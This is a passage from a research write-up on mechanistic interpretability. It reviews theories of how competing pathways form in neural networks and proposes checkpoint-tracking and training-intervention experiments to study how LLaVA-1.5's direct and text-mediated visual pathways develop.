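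where $V_{\text{left}}$ is how much the unit's activity varies when only the left half changes, and $V_{\text{right}}$ is the same for the right half. A unit that responds equally to both halves scores 0, and one that responds to only one half scores 1 or −1.

After normal training, the scores clustered around 0. After a long enough blur, the units responded only to the left half, despite later training on sharp images. Accuracy fell much less than this change in routing would suggest, because one half of a picture is often enough to classify it.

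The effect on accuracy was larger when the task needed both sources. A transformer learned to recognise 400 kinds of action from two frames of a video. For part of training, the two frames came from different videos, and the network had to name the action in one of them. Doing this early in training lowered final accuracy by up to 20%. The drop largely disappeared when the network first learned to reconstruct hidden patches of both frames, a task where each frame helps reconstruct the other.

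Kleinman and colleagues (2022) conclude that developers should train on all types of input from the start, since joining separately pretrained networks may produce a model that can't combine their inputs. That seems too strong for VLMs. Adapted models do combine pictures with questions, and the results of Tang and colleagues suggest that separate training can help if its length is right. Kleinman and colleagues also used two sources of the same kind in their experiments, either halves of a picture or frames of a video, and left unequal sources to future work. A narrower and more plausible prediction is that an adapted VLM can keep a poor early route even after extensive training on good data.

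### Where the inputs merge

A network with two inputs can spend a long time using only one of them. Such a unimodal phase appears even in a small linear model. Let two inputs have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let $s_1 > s_2$ be their covariances with the target. Each input has its own two-layer path, and the paths merge only at the output. If training starts from very small weights, the strengths of the paths follow

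$$\frac{dK_1}{dt} = 2K_1(s_1 - K_1 - \rho K_2), \qquad \frac{dK_2}{dt} = 2K_2(s_2 - K_2 - \rho K_1).$$

Path 1 grows faster and levels off near $s_1$. From then on, path 2 grows in proportion to $s_2 - \rho s_1$, because the first input already accounts for part of what the second could explain. If the network begins to use the inputs at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, then

$$\frac{t_2}{t_1} \approx 1 + \frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_2 - \rho s_1}.$$

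The more the two inputs overlap, the longer the network relies on only the first. With $s_1 = 0.8$, $s_2 = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the second input takes twice as long to learn as the first. At $\rho = 0.7$ it takes six times as long, and at $\rho = 0.75$ the network never learns to use it.

If the inputs merge before the last layer, both paths share that layer. As its weights grow, both inputs are learned faster, and the network starts to use them at about the same time. In deeper linear networks, the unimodal phase, when the network uses only one input, lasts longer the later the inputs merge. This phase can become permanent if the network has more parameters than the data can determine.

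Covariance depends on an input's scale as well as on how informative it is. If the inputs have different variances, the network may therefore start with the one that has larger values, even if it is less useful.

A VLM receives an image and a question. It should first learn the answers it can guess from the question alone, and take longest to use the image where those guesses are usually right, as with the colour of bananas. The text-mediated pathway combines image and question in earlier layers than the direct pathway does, so by analogy the model should start using it first. This is the opposite of the order suggested by the depth of the two pathways.

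The analogy to two separate encoders that merge at some depth is loose, because image tokens and words pass through the same weights from the language model's first layer onwards. The text side of a VLM has also done most of its learning before training on images begins.

### Weights that many paths share

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied paths that share some of their layers, which is closer to a transformer. Their networks are linear but have gates, switches that open or close parts of the network for each input. For the weight matrix $W_e$ on a connection $e$, training follows

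$$\tau \frac{dW_e}{dt} = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}(e)} W_{\text{after}}^{T}\, \mathcal{E}(p)\, W_{\text{before}}^{T}.$$

The sum has one term for every path $p$ through the connection. In each term, $\mathcal{E}(p)$ is the error remaining on that path, and the other two factors are the products of the weights after and before the connection. Other things being equal, a connection on many paths learns faster because its sum has more terms.

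In an example from Saxe and colleagues, $M$ input sources and $M$ outputs share one middle layer, and each source trains with $K$ of the outputs. Each source's own weights lie on $K$ trained paths, while the middle layer lies on all $KM$. The middle layer's strengths changed $\sqrt{M}$ times as much as those of the source weights. With seven sources and four trained outputs for each, the network answered correctly even for pairs it had never trained on. Saxe and colleagues describe learning in such networks as a race between paths, biased towards shared representations.

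If comparisons, spatial relations and multiple-choice questions all use the heads that bring image information into the question, those heads should strengthen quickly. This supports the idea that the fallback pathway for naming objects is a side effect of training on other questions.

The theory assumes gates that are set by hand and treats them as part of the data. In a transformer, the attention weights act as gates, and the model has to learn them. The equations can therefore predict how fast a route strengthens once it is open, but not which routes will open.

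### One mechanism can help another form

Routes that share parts can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to label, and one of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third. Each class kept the same label throughout training.

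The model can solve this task by copying the matching character's label, as the small transformers in the previous section did. It can also use recall, where it learns the right label during training and then selects it from the two in the prompt. To tell the two methods apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels so that copying and recall gave different answers.

The model learned copying first, had both mechanisms from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then switched to recall. The second layer barely changed during this switch. Replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training left their behaviour nearly the same, except at the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the preceding position and began attending to the current one.

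Recall had helped copying form. When the labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, only copying could work. A new model struggled to learn it, but learned quickly when its second layer came from the finished recall model. That layer might have kept traces of earlier copying, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with layers from a model trained only on recall. Only layers taken between roughly 10 and 32 million sequences into training helped. Copying never appeared in a model that had already fully learned recall.

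They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", and they reproduce it with a small loss function:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\,\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2.$$

Copying and recall share the vectors $b$ and $c$, but copying also uses $a$, while recall uses $d$. Stars mark target values, and the product $\otimes$ means that a mechanism works only if all three of its vectors match their targets. A positive $\mu$ makes recall the better solution in the end, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for keeping both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has 20, which makes recall slower to learn. Copying forms first, and then $a$ shrinks back to zero as $d$ grows.

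When $\mu = 0$, the faster mechanism stays. Singh and colleagues tested this in real transformers by making the matching character identical to the one the model had to label, which removes a disadvantage of copying. Copying then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

The two visual pathways also share parts, since both need image tokens that hold the relevant fact in readable form. Training that improves those tokens for one pathway should help the other. The text-mediated pathway could therefore carry object names first and the direct pathway take over later, as the leftover account of the fallback proposes. But copying faded, whereas Qwen3-VL's fallback still works. For the loss function to explain this difference, $\alpha$ would have to be small for the visual pathways, so that keeping both adds little to the loss.

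### Predictions for the two pathways

Most of these theories assume that each route has its own weights or its own input. In a VLM, both pathways start from the same image tokens, and an attention head uses the same matrices at every position. If training makes a head better at finding the square from the word "top", the same head may also get better at finding it from the final token. The pathways could therefore strengthen together, whereas a theory of separate paths predicts that one will dominate.

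Text pretraining causes a second mismatch between the theories and VLMs. Winner-take-all growth requires links that start weak, but some of a VLM's links are already strong when image training begins. The theories should apply best to links that text pretraining left weak, and to native models that start from random weights.

| Theory | Prediction for a VLM | Weakest point of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
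| Early advantage, Kleinman and colleagues (2023) | Blocking one pathway early permanently moves shared tasks to the other, while a late block changes little | The two paths have no weights in common |
| Modality competition, Huang, Lin and colleagues | Runs with different seeds settle early on different pathways, separately for each task | Each input has its own encoder and random starting weights |
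| Trained starting point, Tang and colleagues | The pathway with the strongest inherited links wins unless an earlier stage strengthens the other | Separate training there prepares encoders, not attention links |
| Critical periods in nonlinear networks, Kleinman and colleagues (2022) | A poor early route can survive long training on good data | Both sources are of the same kind |
| Unimodal phase | The model relies on the question first, and the text-mediated pathway comes into use before the direct one | Image and text share weights from the language model's first layer |
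| Neural race, Saxe and colleagues | Heads that serve many kinds of question strengthen fastest | The gates are fixed in advance, but attention has to be learned |
| Strategy coopetition, Singh and colleagues | One pathway helps the other to form and then loses tasks to it | The early mechanism faded, but the visual fallback still works |

The theories disagree most clearly about which pathway develops first. If path depth matters most, the direct pathway should, but if inherited links or the point of merging matter more, the text-mediated pathway should. They also disagree about what happens if one pathway is missing early in training. Under pure competition, the other pathway should develop faster, because more of the error is left for it to learn from. Under coopetition, it could develop more slowly, because it loses the benefit of the parts the two pathways share.

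## How could routing be tracked across training checkpoints?

None of the studies described so far tracked the direct and text-mediated pathways during a VLM's training. Researchers could do this by saving many checkpoints from a training run and repeating the patching experiments of Salazar and colleagues on each one. Similar work on text-only models shows what such a study could find and how it could go wrong.

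### Tracking circuits in text models

Much of this work uses the Pythia models because each has 154 public checkpoints. They were saved at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across model sizes, the heads that copy the right name formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task.

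Individual heads then changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Performance stayed about the same because other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each step of the finished circuit contributed at earlier checkpoints. These contributions were stable, so they concluded that the algorithm persists even when the heads that carry it out change.

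However, they made this comparison only at checkpoints where every type of head in the circuit had already appeared. They consider circuits from earlier checkpoints, where the model does the task badly, "generally not meaningful". Their result therefore doesn't rule out that the model did something else first.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the same task in the first few thousand training steps and found that Pythia models go through a period of preferring the wrong name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right one of the two names only 31.7% of the time, although its general text prediction was improving. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine additional training runs, each with a different seed, data order or set of starting weights.

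At step 2,000, heads that copy the repeated name ("John") were already active, but the head that later suppresses it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. That share rose to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin used patching to measure the change. They scored the model by its logit for the right name minus its logit for the repeated one. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities.) They then replaced the internal vector at the second "John" with one from a prompt that had a different name there. At step 2,000 this raised the average score from −0.75 to +0.20, while at the end of training it lowered the score from 3.79 to −0.33. The position had gone from harmful to essential during training, which no one could have inferred from the finished model.

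Both studies depended on having checkpoints at the right times. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested two OLMo-2 models on prompts with labelled examples. Both models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 and 42 billion tokens, so the study can't show when that ability began. In the larger model, the ability to find a label by matching the class of an example appeared last and was present by 630 billion tokens. The study also tested six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, but the model performed at chance on all of them, so they gave no evidence about the order in which these abilities develop.

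### Choosing a VLM

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the most practical model to track. Its data and code are public, and Salazar and colleagues have mapped the pathways of the finished model. Xiu and colleagues have shown that an outside team can repeat its training. Palacios and colleagues trained only some of its layers, so a new study could look for changes in the layers they found most important.

However, LLaVA-1.5-7B can't do all the tasks that worked for Qwen3-VL. The table shows its accuracy on the drawings, as Salazar and colleagues report it in their appendix. Each task has four possible answers.

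| Task on drawings | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 100% | 24.5% |
| Localization | 75.8% | 27.5% |
| Spatial relations | 28.5% | 24.8% |

Even at the end of training, the model scores close to chance on spatial relations, the main task for studying the text-mediated pathway. Two sets of simple two-object scenes, where the answer is always "left" or "right", are a good replacement. The model scored 100% and 96.4% on them, and each set contains just over 200 mirrored pairs, which is enough for patching.

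LLaVA's backup routes seem less complete than Qwen3-VL's, so knockouts should reveal more about when each link becomes important during training in LLaVA. Stopping the final token from reading the question lowered LLaVA's score on localization in drawings by 47.2 points, but did not lower Qwen3-VL-4B's.

A few other VLMs come with intermediate checkpoints. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases an open multimodal model with all its training data and code, the "major intermediate checkpoints", and the model after each stage of post-training. These checkpoints are useful for studying later changes, but may be too far apart to show how a route first forms.

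*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language VLM for cybersecurity, with checkpoints from every phase of training, including intermediate steps. Its developers ran each phase only once because one phase took about two weeks on two GPUs. But each part of the vision phase took only about two hours, so another team could repeat that phase with several seeds. The main risk is that the model is too weak for the tasks, since the paper is partly about the limits of its visual grounding.

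The spacing of public checkpoints for text models also varies widely. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first stage, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. LLaVA-1.5's whole instruction-tuning stage takes about 5,200 steps, so either schedule would miss much or all of it.

### Which checkpoints to save

With the published batch sizes, LLaVA-1.5's connector stage takes about 2,180 steps. Xiu and colleagues saved four evenly spaced checkpoints per stage, so their first instruction-tuning checkpoint falls at roughly step 1,300 of that stage, after about 166,000 examples.

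*To Sink or Not to Sink* found that some image tokens develop unusually large values early in instruction tuning, but its first checkpoint from that stage was at step 400, which is probably too late to track how those values emerge. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), which includes a visual-dialogue setting, used a better schedule, saving 33 checkpoints over 20,000 steps, starting with steps 0, 150, 300 and 500.

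A schedule of 40 checkpoints for LLaVA-1.5 could look like this.

| Stage | Steps to save | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Connector stage | 0, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 1,536 and the end | 11 |
| Instruction tuning | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, then every 256 steps to 5,120, and the end | 26 |
| Instruction tuning, extra | 522, 1,546 and 2,570 | 3 |

Step 0 is Vicuna, a text-only model, with an untrained connector. The connector's image tokens are meaningless to Vicuna, so any patching effect at this checkpoint shows how large an effect can be without a working visual pathway.

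Each of the three extra checkpoints comes ten steps after another checkpoint, to show how much the results fluctuate over a short time. In a small VLM trained alternately on text-only and image-caption data, *Looking to Learn* (2025) found that scores on questions about photographs moved up and down by 5 to 10%, depending on which kind of data came last. With widely spaced checkpoints, such a swing could look like a pathway forming or disappearing.

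The study also needs several training runs, because the order in which the pathways form could be due to chance. If both orders were equally likely, three runs would all agree 25% of the time and five runs about 6% of the time, so five is a reasonable minimum. The runs would differ in the connector's starting weights and the order of the data, but all would start from the same Vicuna, so agreement between them would not show that a VLM built on a different language model develops in the same way.

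### Why the restoration score fails early in training

Salazar and colleagues calculate the restoration score only for pairs where the model answers correctly for both images. This restriction makes sense for a finished model but causes three problems at early checkpoints.

The most obvious problem is that few pairs remain. If the model gets 30% of images right and its errors are independent, it gets both images right in only 9% of pairs, or 18 out of 200. Random guessing among four answers would give about 12, so most of those 18 could be luck. A model that always answers "left" leaves no pairs, because the two images in a pair have different answers.

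The remaining pairs also change as the model learns. Suppose the model always uses the direct pathway for 100 easy pairs and the text-mediated pathway for 100 hard pairs. An early checkpoint gets only the easy pairs right, so patching the question's tokens gives an average score of 0. A later checkpoint gets all the pairs right, and the average is 0.5. The route for each pair never changed, but the higher average makes it look as if the text-mediated pathway formed between the two checkpoints.

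Finally, the score becomes unstable when the two images give similar probabilities. Suppose the model gives "star" a probability of 0.25 on the square drawing and 0.27 on the star drawing. If a patch happens to raise the probability by 0.01, the score is

$$\frac{0.26 - 0.25}{0.27 - 0.25} = 0.5.$$

If it happens to lower the probability by 0.01, the score is −0.5. Positive and negative scores like these would cancel out over many pairs, but Salazar and colleagues set negative scores to 0, so the average becomes 0.25 and random noise looks like a weak pathway. Setting negative scores to 0 would also hide a real reversal like the one Dahiya and Blondin found.

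Probabilities can be misleading even when the model ranks the allowed answers correctly, as when Qwen3-VL gave "center" a higher probability than any of the four allowed answers. LLaVA may have the same problem after the connector stage, before it has learned to reply with a single word.

### A measure for every checkpoint

Logit differences avoid most of these problems. Let $s$ be the model's logit for "star" minus its logit for "square". For each pair, the researcher calculates

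$$E = s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{square}}, \qquad G = s_{\text{star}} - s_{\text{square}},$$

where the subscripts stand for the same three runs as in the restoration score. $G$ is how strongly the model distinguishes the two images, and $E$ is how much of that difference the patch carries over. Both can be negative, and neither depends on how much the model wants to say something else.

The researcher should use the same pairs at every checkpoint, whether or not the model answers them correctly, and divide only after adding up the results:

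$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\sum E}{\sum G}.$$

This way, a pair that the model barely distinguishes contributes little to the result. In the example above, the noisy values of $E$ would cancel out. If the model can't distinguish the images at all, $\sum G$ is close to zero and transfer is meaningless. The study should then report no measurement at that checkpoint rather than a transfer of 0, which would mean that the model distinguishes the images but doesn't use the patched tokens to do so.

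Each curve should come with the average $G$ and the coverage, which is the share of pairs where the model answers correctly for both images. It would also help to plot a separate curve for the pairs that the model gets right from some early checkpoint onwards. If this curve has the same shape as the one for all pairs, the change doesn't come from the model learning harder pairs.

The weakness of a logit difference is that it can rise because "square" has become less likely, even if the model now prefers "circle". Dahiya and Blondin dealt with this by checking whether the right name scored higher than both the original alternative and a name that was not in the prompt. Their main result held in all four models on the simple difference, but it was statistically clear in only two on the stricter measure. A VLM study could use a third shape in the same way.

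Easy tasks help more than any formula because they give useful measurements earlier in training. The drawings could start with two possible shapes, and the questions about relations could use only "left" and "right". The study should also include written versions of the drawings, such as "A red square is above a blue circle". Vicuna can answer questions about these before it receives any image tokens, so they show which routes it already uses for text.

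For individual heads, the researcher needs two curves. One tracks the finished model's important heads back through training, as Dahiya and Blondin did, and the other tracks the most important heads, reselected at each checkpoint. Since heads can change function, a researcher with only the first curve might mistake a pathway that moved to different heads for a new one.

### What the study would cost

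With 200 pairs, 3 groups of tokens (image, question and final token) and 32 layers, patching one layer at a time takes

$$200 \times 3 \times 32 = 19{,}200$$

runs of the model for each task and checkpoint. Three tasks and 40 checkpoints bring this to about 2.3 million. Adding the formatting tokens as a fourth group would raise it to about 3.1 million, but is probably worth it, since Kim and colleagues found that image information can pass through them.

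Each run processes about 640 tokens, most of them image tokens, and needs roughly 9 trillion calculations. An A100 GPU working at 40% of its maximum speed could do about 14 of these runs per second. The 3.1 million runs would take about 61 hours on one GPU. Knockouts and corrupted patching at all layers would add only a few hours, because they don't require a separate run for each layer.

Training takes more compute. The two stages take about 26 hours on eight A100s, or 208 GPU-hours. Five runs with all the measurements would take about 1,370 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on a single eight-GPU machine. This is well within a university group's resources.

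At 2 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, so 40 full checkpoints would take about 560 GB. One run needs only about 420 GB, because the language model, Vicuna, doesn't change during the connector stage. The researcher can store Vicuna once and save only the connector, which is about 42 MB, at each checkpoint in that stage. Five runs take about 2 TB.

These checkpoints are enough to measure the model, but resuming its training exactly also requires the optimizer's internal state. That state could add around 84 GB per checkpoint, so it makes sense to save it at only a few points.

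### What the results could look like

The left-right scenes would give the clearest evidence on the text-mediated pathway. The table gives invented values for the transfer from the question's tokens, at the middle layer where that transfer is highest.

| Origin of the pathway | End of connector stage | Instruction tuning, step 128 | Step 1,024 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
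| Adjusted | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Built | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the pathway is inherited, transfer should be high as soon as the model can distinguish the images, and the heads involved should be those Vicuna uses for written descriptions. $G$ may still rise during instruction tuning as the model becomes more confident. If training adjusts the pathway, transfer starts low or peaks at a different layer. If training builds the pathway, the model first distinguishes the images by another route, with no transfer from the question, and later starts using heads that had no such role in Vicuna.

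The same method works for the direct pathway if the researcher patches the image tokens in late layers instead. To determine which pathway came first, the researcher could compare the first checkpoints at which each reaches half its final strength. If both reach it between the same two checkpoints, the order remains unknown.

Tracking the backup route for recognition requires two curves, one for the ordinary transfer from the question's tokens and one for corrupted patching. The route's three possible histories would produce different combinations of these curves.

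| History of the fallback | Transfer from the question's tokens | Corrupted patching |
|---|---|---|
| Left over from early training | rises, then falls | rises and stays high |
| Habit from text-only pretraining | stays near 0 | works by the end of the connector stage |
| Side effect of other questions | stays near 0 | starts to work as the model learns spatial relations |

Salazar and colleagues report corrupted patching results only for Qwen3-VL-4B, so the study should first check whether the fully trained LLaVA also has this fallback.

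Some results would be hard to interpret. The most likely of these is that LLaVA can't distinguish the images at the end of the connector stage, leaving no transfer to measure. That wouldn't show whether the heads are unable to carry the information, or can carry it but don't yet detect it in the image tokens.

Researchers could investigate this by copying heads between checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's finished weights into a checkpoint from the period when the model preferred the wrong name. This closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the finished model's score, depending on model size. In LLaVA, a researcher could copy the finished heads of the text-mediated pathway into the checkpoint from the end of the connector stage. If the model then answers correctly, changes in those heads were enough. If it doesn't, the image tokens or other parts of the model probably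 had to change as well.

A sudden rise in transfer could also mean either that the model switched routes for all pairs at once or that it switched for different pairs at different times between two checkpoints. Plotting each pair separately would help distinguish these cases if the checkpoints are close enough together.

The last two histories in the table are also difficult to separate. A habit from text-only pretraining might not appear until instruction tuning makes the image tokens easier to read in earlier layers. Corrupted patching would then start to work at about the time the model learns spatial relations, which is also what would happen if the fallback were a side effect of learning them. More checkpoints would not separate the two histories, but training a model without any questions about spatial relations might.

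## Which interventions during training would show what causes a pathway to form?

Training a VLM without questions about spatial relations can show what those questions cause, but only if everything else matches an ordinary run. Palacios and colleagues made a similarly controlled change by training only some layers of LLaVA-1.5, but they compared benchmark scores rather than pathways. Work on induction heads in small transformers provides the most detailed example of this approach.

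### Clamping part of a circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) overwrote some of a transformer's activations at every training step while the rest of the network learned with those changes in place. The method, which they call clamping, borrows from optogenetics, a technique neuroscientists use to control chosen neurons.

Their transformer had two layers with eight attention heads each, and it labelled handwritten characters, as in the group's later study of strategy coopetition. But here the labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to copy the correct one of the two labels in the prompt. For a while it guessed between them, with about 50% accuracy. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

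Learning can be sudden when several parts must all work before any of them is useful. In the simplest case, the output is a product $abc$ with a target of 1, and the error is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc).$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If a researcher clamps $b$ and $c$ to 1, the rate becomes $1 - a$, which starts at 0.9, and $a$ approaches its target smoothly, without a plateau. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern using vectors instead of single numbers. A smooth curve after clamping therefore suggests that only one part is still learning, while a remaining plateau suggests that at least two parts that depend on each other are still learning.

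They applied this test to the induction circuit, in which the first layer passes each character to its label's position and the second layer does the matching and copying.

| Clamped to work perfectly | Still to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention only | everything else | much the same |
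| First layer | matching and copying | sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | copying | smoothly |
| Copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | matching | almost smoothly |

They concluded that three interacting parts set the timing: the first layer, matching and copying. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy.

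Clamping also showed why some data delays the circuit. Adding classes of character made matching take longer to learn, and adding labels made copying take much longer, but neither change slowed the other step. In an ordinary run, both changes just make the induction head appear later.

Singh and colleagues compared this with a measurement on checkpoints from an ordinary run. They replaced the matching step in each checkpoint with a perfect one and measured the loss, which fell suddenly across checkpoints. When matching was perfect throughout training, the model learned copying smoothly, so copying in the ordinary run had been held back until matching improved. The checkpoints alone would have wrongly suggested that copying itself has several interacting parts.

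Another experiment switched off all but one of the second-layer heads from the start of training. Whichever head remained, the model still learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly. Knocking out heads in the finished model could not have shown that the extra heads sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

### Why longer prompts delay induction heads

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculated how long an induction head takes to form. Their simplified two-layer transformer is given $N$ labelled items and has to output the label of one of them. It has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item's vector. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training.

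Only three of these numbers end up large. $\alpha$ makes each label attend to its item, $\beta$ makes the final position attend to the label of the matching item, and $\gamma$ copies that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. This is good evidence that the other 16 don't help it form.

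For the three-number version, they proved that $\gamma$ always forms first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$, in times that grow as

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2).$$

Here $\Theta(N^2)$ means that the time grows in proportion to $N^2$ when $N$ is large, so doubling the number of items makes the whole circuit take about four times as long.

An untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly, so the output receives an average in which the right label has a weight of about $1/N$. This weak signal is enough to start training $\gamma$. The signal for $\beta$ is weaker by another factor of $1/N$, because it also depends on how much of each item has reached its label through the untrained first layer. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have formed, $\alpha$ gets a strong signal and forms quickly.

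The later steps of the circuit thus form before the earlier ones. If the same holds for the text-mediated pathway, the model should learn to move information from the question to the final token before it learns to move information from the image to the question. Text pretraining probably already provides the link from the question to the final token.

The result also suggests varying the number of image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576, which a researcher could reduce to 144 by averaging each group of four neighbours. If the quadratic rule held exactly, the link from image to question would form in a sixteenth of the time. The real effect should be much smaller, since an object covers many tokens and the attention heads of an adapted model don't start from zero. The proof also assumes that the input vectors are at right angles to each other and that the question always concerns the last item.

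### Blocking the direct pathway

Experiments on visual pathways should distinguish between inheritance, competition and scaffolding, where one pathway helps another form. More than one of these can occur, as Singh and colleagues (2025) found for copying and recall.

To test the role of the direct pathway, a researcher can keep the attention knockout mask on while the model trains. The mask has to block attention to the image tokens from the last prompt token and from every answer token, because in training the model predicts each word of the answer from the tokens before it. It also has to block attention from the formatting tokens to the image tokens, or information could leak through them. Any example with the question before the image needs reordering, because otherwise its answer would have no route to the image.

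A block meant to last the whole run should begin in the connector stage, because otherwise the connector will already have adapted its image tokens to the heads of the direct pathway. Caption examples then need an instruction between the image and the caption to keep the text-mediated route open.

Shorter blocks can test whether timing matters. Starting from an ordinary run, the researcher blocks the pathway for 1,000 steps, either at the start of instruction tuning or from step 3,000, and then removes the block. If pathways compete, only the early block should have a lasting effect. A late block may also leave little error for training to correct. When Salazar and colleagues blocked this link in the finished LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model lost only 0.5 percentage points on recognition in drawings and 5.5 on localization.

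The control run should block the same number of links from text to image, chosen at random, so that both pathways stay open. If the control run changes as much as the experimental run, the cause is probably general disruption.

The researcher should also test the direct pathway when the block ends, before any more training. If it works immediately, it may be inherited, but it may also have gained strength during the block through heads it shares with the text-mediated pathway. Comparing its strength then with its strength at the end of the connector stage would show how much it gained while blocked.

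### Blocking the text-mediated pathway

The opposite experiment prevents the question tokens from attending to the image. Blocking the formatting tokens after the question as well would give the cleanest test of the direct pathway. A second version that leaves the formatting tokens unblocked would show how much image information they can carry.

Applying the same block to the finished LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced its recognition in drawings to chance. If a model trained with the block recognizes shapes well, the task doesn't require text mediation, and the finished model's drop to chance shows only that it had come to depend on information in the question's words.

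The result could be different for spatial relations. Salazar and colleagues suggest that image tokens mainly supply the properties of objects, while text tokens do most of the comparing and combining. If so, the direct pathway might never learn relations well, however long it trains. Under the competition hypothesis, the direct pathway should take over only the tasks it can do.

### Changing the starting model

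Park and colleagues found that two VLMs with the same language model but different image training data used largely the same attention heads to find images. The reverse comparison, with different language models trained on the same image data, is still missing. Training each of two language models on each of two image datasets would cover both comparisons. If text pretraining determines the pathways, they should differ mainly between language models.

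The language models need the same architecture, or a difference in design could explain the result. Copies of one model saved at different points in its text pretraining, like those of Keh and colleagues, meet this condition.

Resetting particular heads would be a more direct test of inheritance. The researcher finds the heads that Vicuna uses to carry facts from a written description to the question's words, and gives them random weights before training on images. The control resets the same number of other heads. If text mediation forms later than in the control, the reset heads probably help it form. If it forms as early as in the control but through other heads, text pretraining may still have supplied those heads.

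Only training from scratch fully removes the influence of text pretraining. LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples are far too few to teach language to a 7-billion-parameter model, so this experiment needs a small model with a limited vocabulary.

### Changing the data or the order of training

Finished models can shift towards the text-mediated pathway when they are given a list of possible answers, a question about spatial relations, or a photograph instead of a drawing. Training on more such examples might make a model use that pathway for other questions too.

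The best way to test this is to change as little of each example as possible:

- **Multiple choice:** keep the image and the answer, and add or remove the list of options.
- **Spatial questions:** replace a question about where an object is with one about what it is, using the same image.
- **Clutter:** add other objects to the image and keep the question.

The researcher should train every model on the same number of examples and test them all on the same questions. If corrupted patching still recovers an object's name in a model trained without spatial questions, those questions aren't necessary for the recognition fallback. In that case, multiple-choice questions might have produced it.

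A researcher can also keep the examples and change which parts of the answers the model learns from. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) measured how much the image helps predict each word, then removed low-scoring words from the loss but kept them in the input. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way gave a larger share of its attention to image tokens in every layer. This shows that the training signal can affect attention throughout the model, but it doesn't show which pathway became stronger. A similar experiment could exclude the answers to spatial questions from the loss, with a control that excludes the same number of other answer words.

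The order of training is another possible cause. A researcher can test this by merging the two stages, training the connector and the language model together from the start on a mix of captions and instructions. The researcher can also reverse the stages by training both parts on instructions first, then freezing the language model and training only the connector on captions. Any change in routing during that last stage must come from the image tokens.

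Merging the training stages probably won't remove either pathway, since InternVL3.5 formed both without a connector-only stage. It could still change which pathway appears first and which tasks use it. All versions need the same examples, number of updates and learning-rate schedule.

### What each explanation predicts

| Intervention | Inheritance | Competition | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the direct pathway, then unblock it | Text mediation forms as usual, and the direct pathway works as soon as the block ends | Text mediation takes over recognition and keeps it after an early block, but not after a late one | If the direct pathway is the helper, text mediation forms late and catches up after the block |
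| Block the text-mediated pathway, then unblock it | The direct pathway forms as usual, and text mediation works as soon as the block ends | The direct pathway takes over the relations questions it can answer, and keeps them | If text mediation is the helper, the direct pathway forms late |
| Start from other language models, or from scratch | Routes and heads follow the language model, and a model from scratch may differ | The strongest initial links win, and from scratch the winner varies with the seed | The helper appears first in every model, even from scratch |
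| Change the data | Both routes survive large changes, and the fallback forms without spatial questions | More questions that favour one pathway also move other tasks to it | Removing the questions that train the helper delays the other route, even for tasks still in the data |
| Merge or reverse the stages | Much the same routes form in any order | The route that gets ahead first keeps the tasks both can do | Both form quickly only if the helper can develop early |

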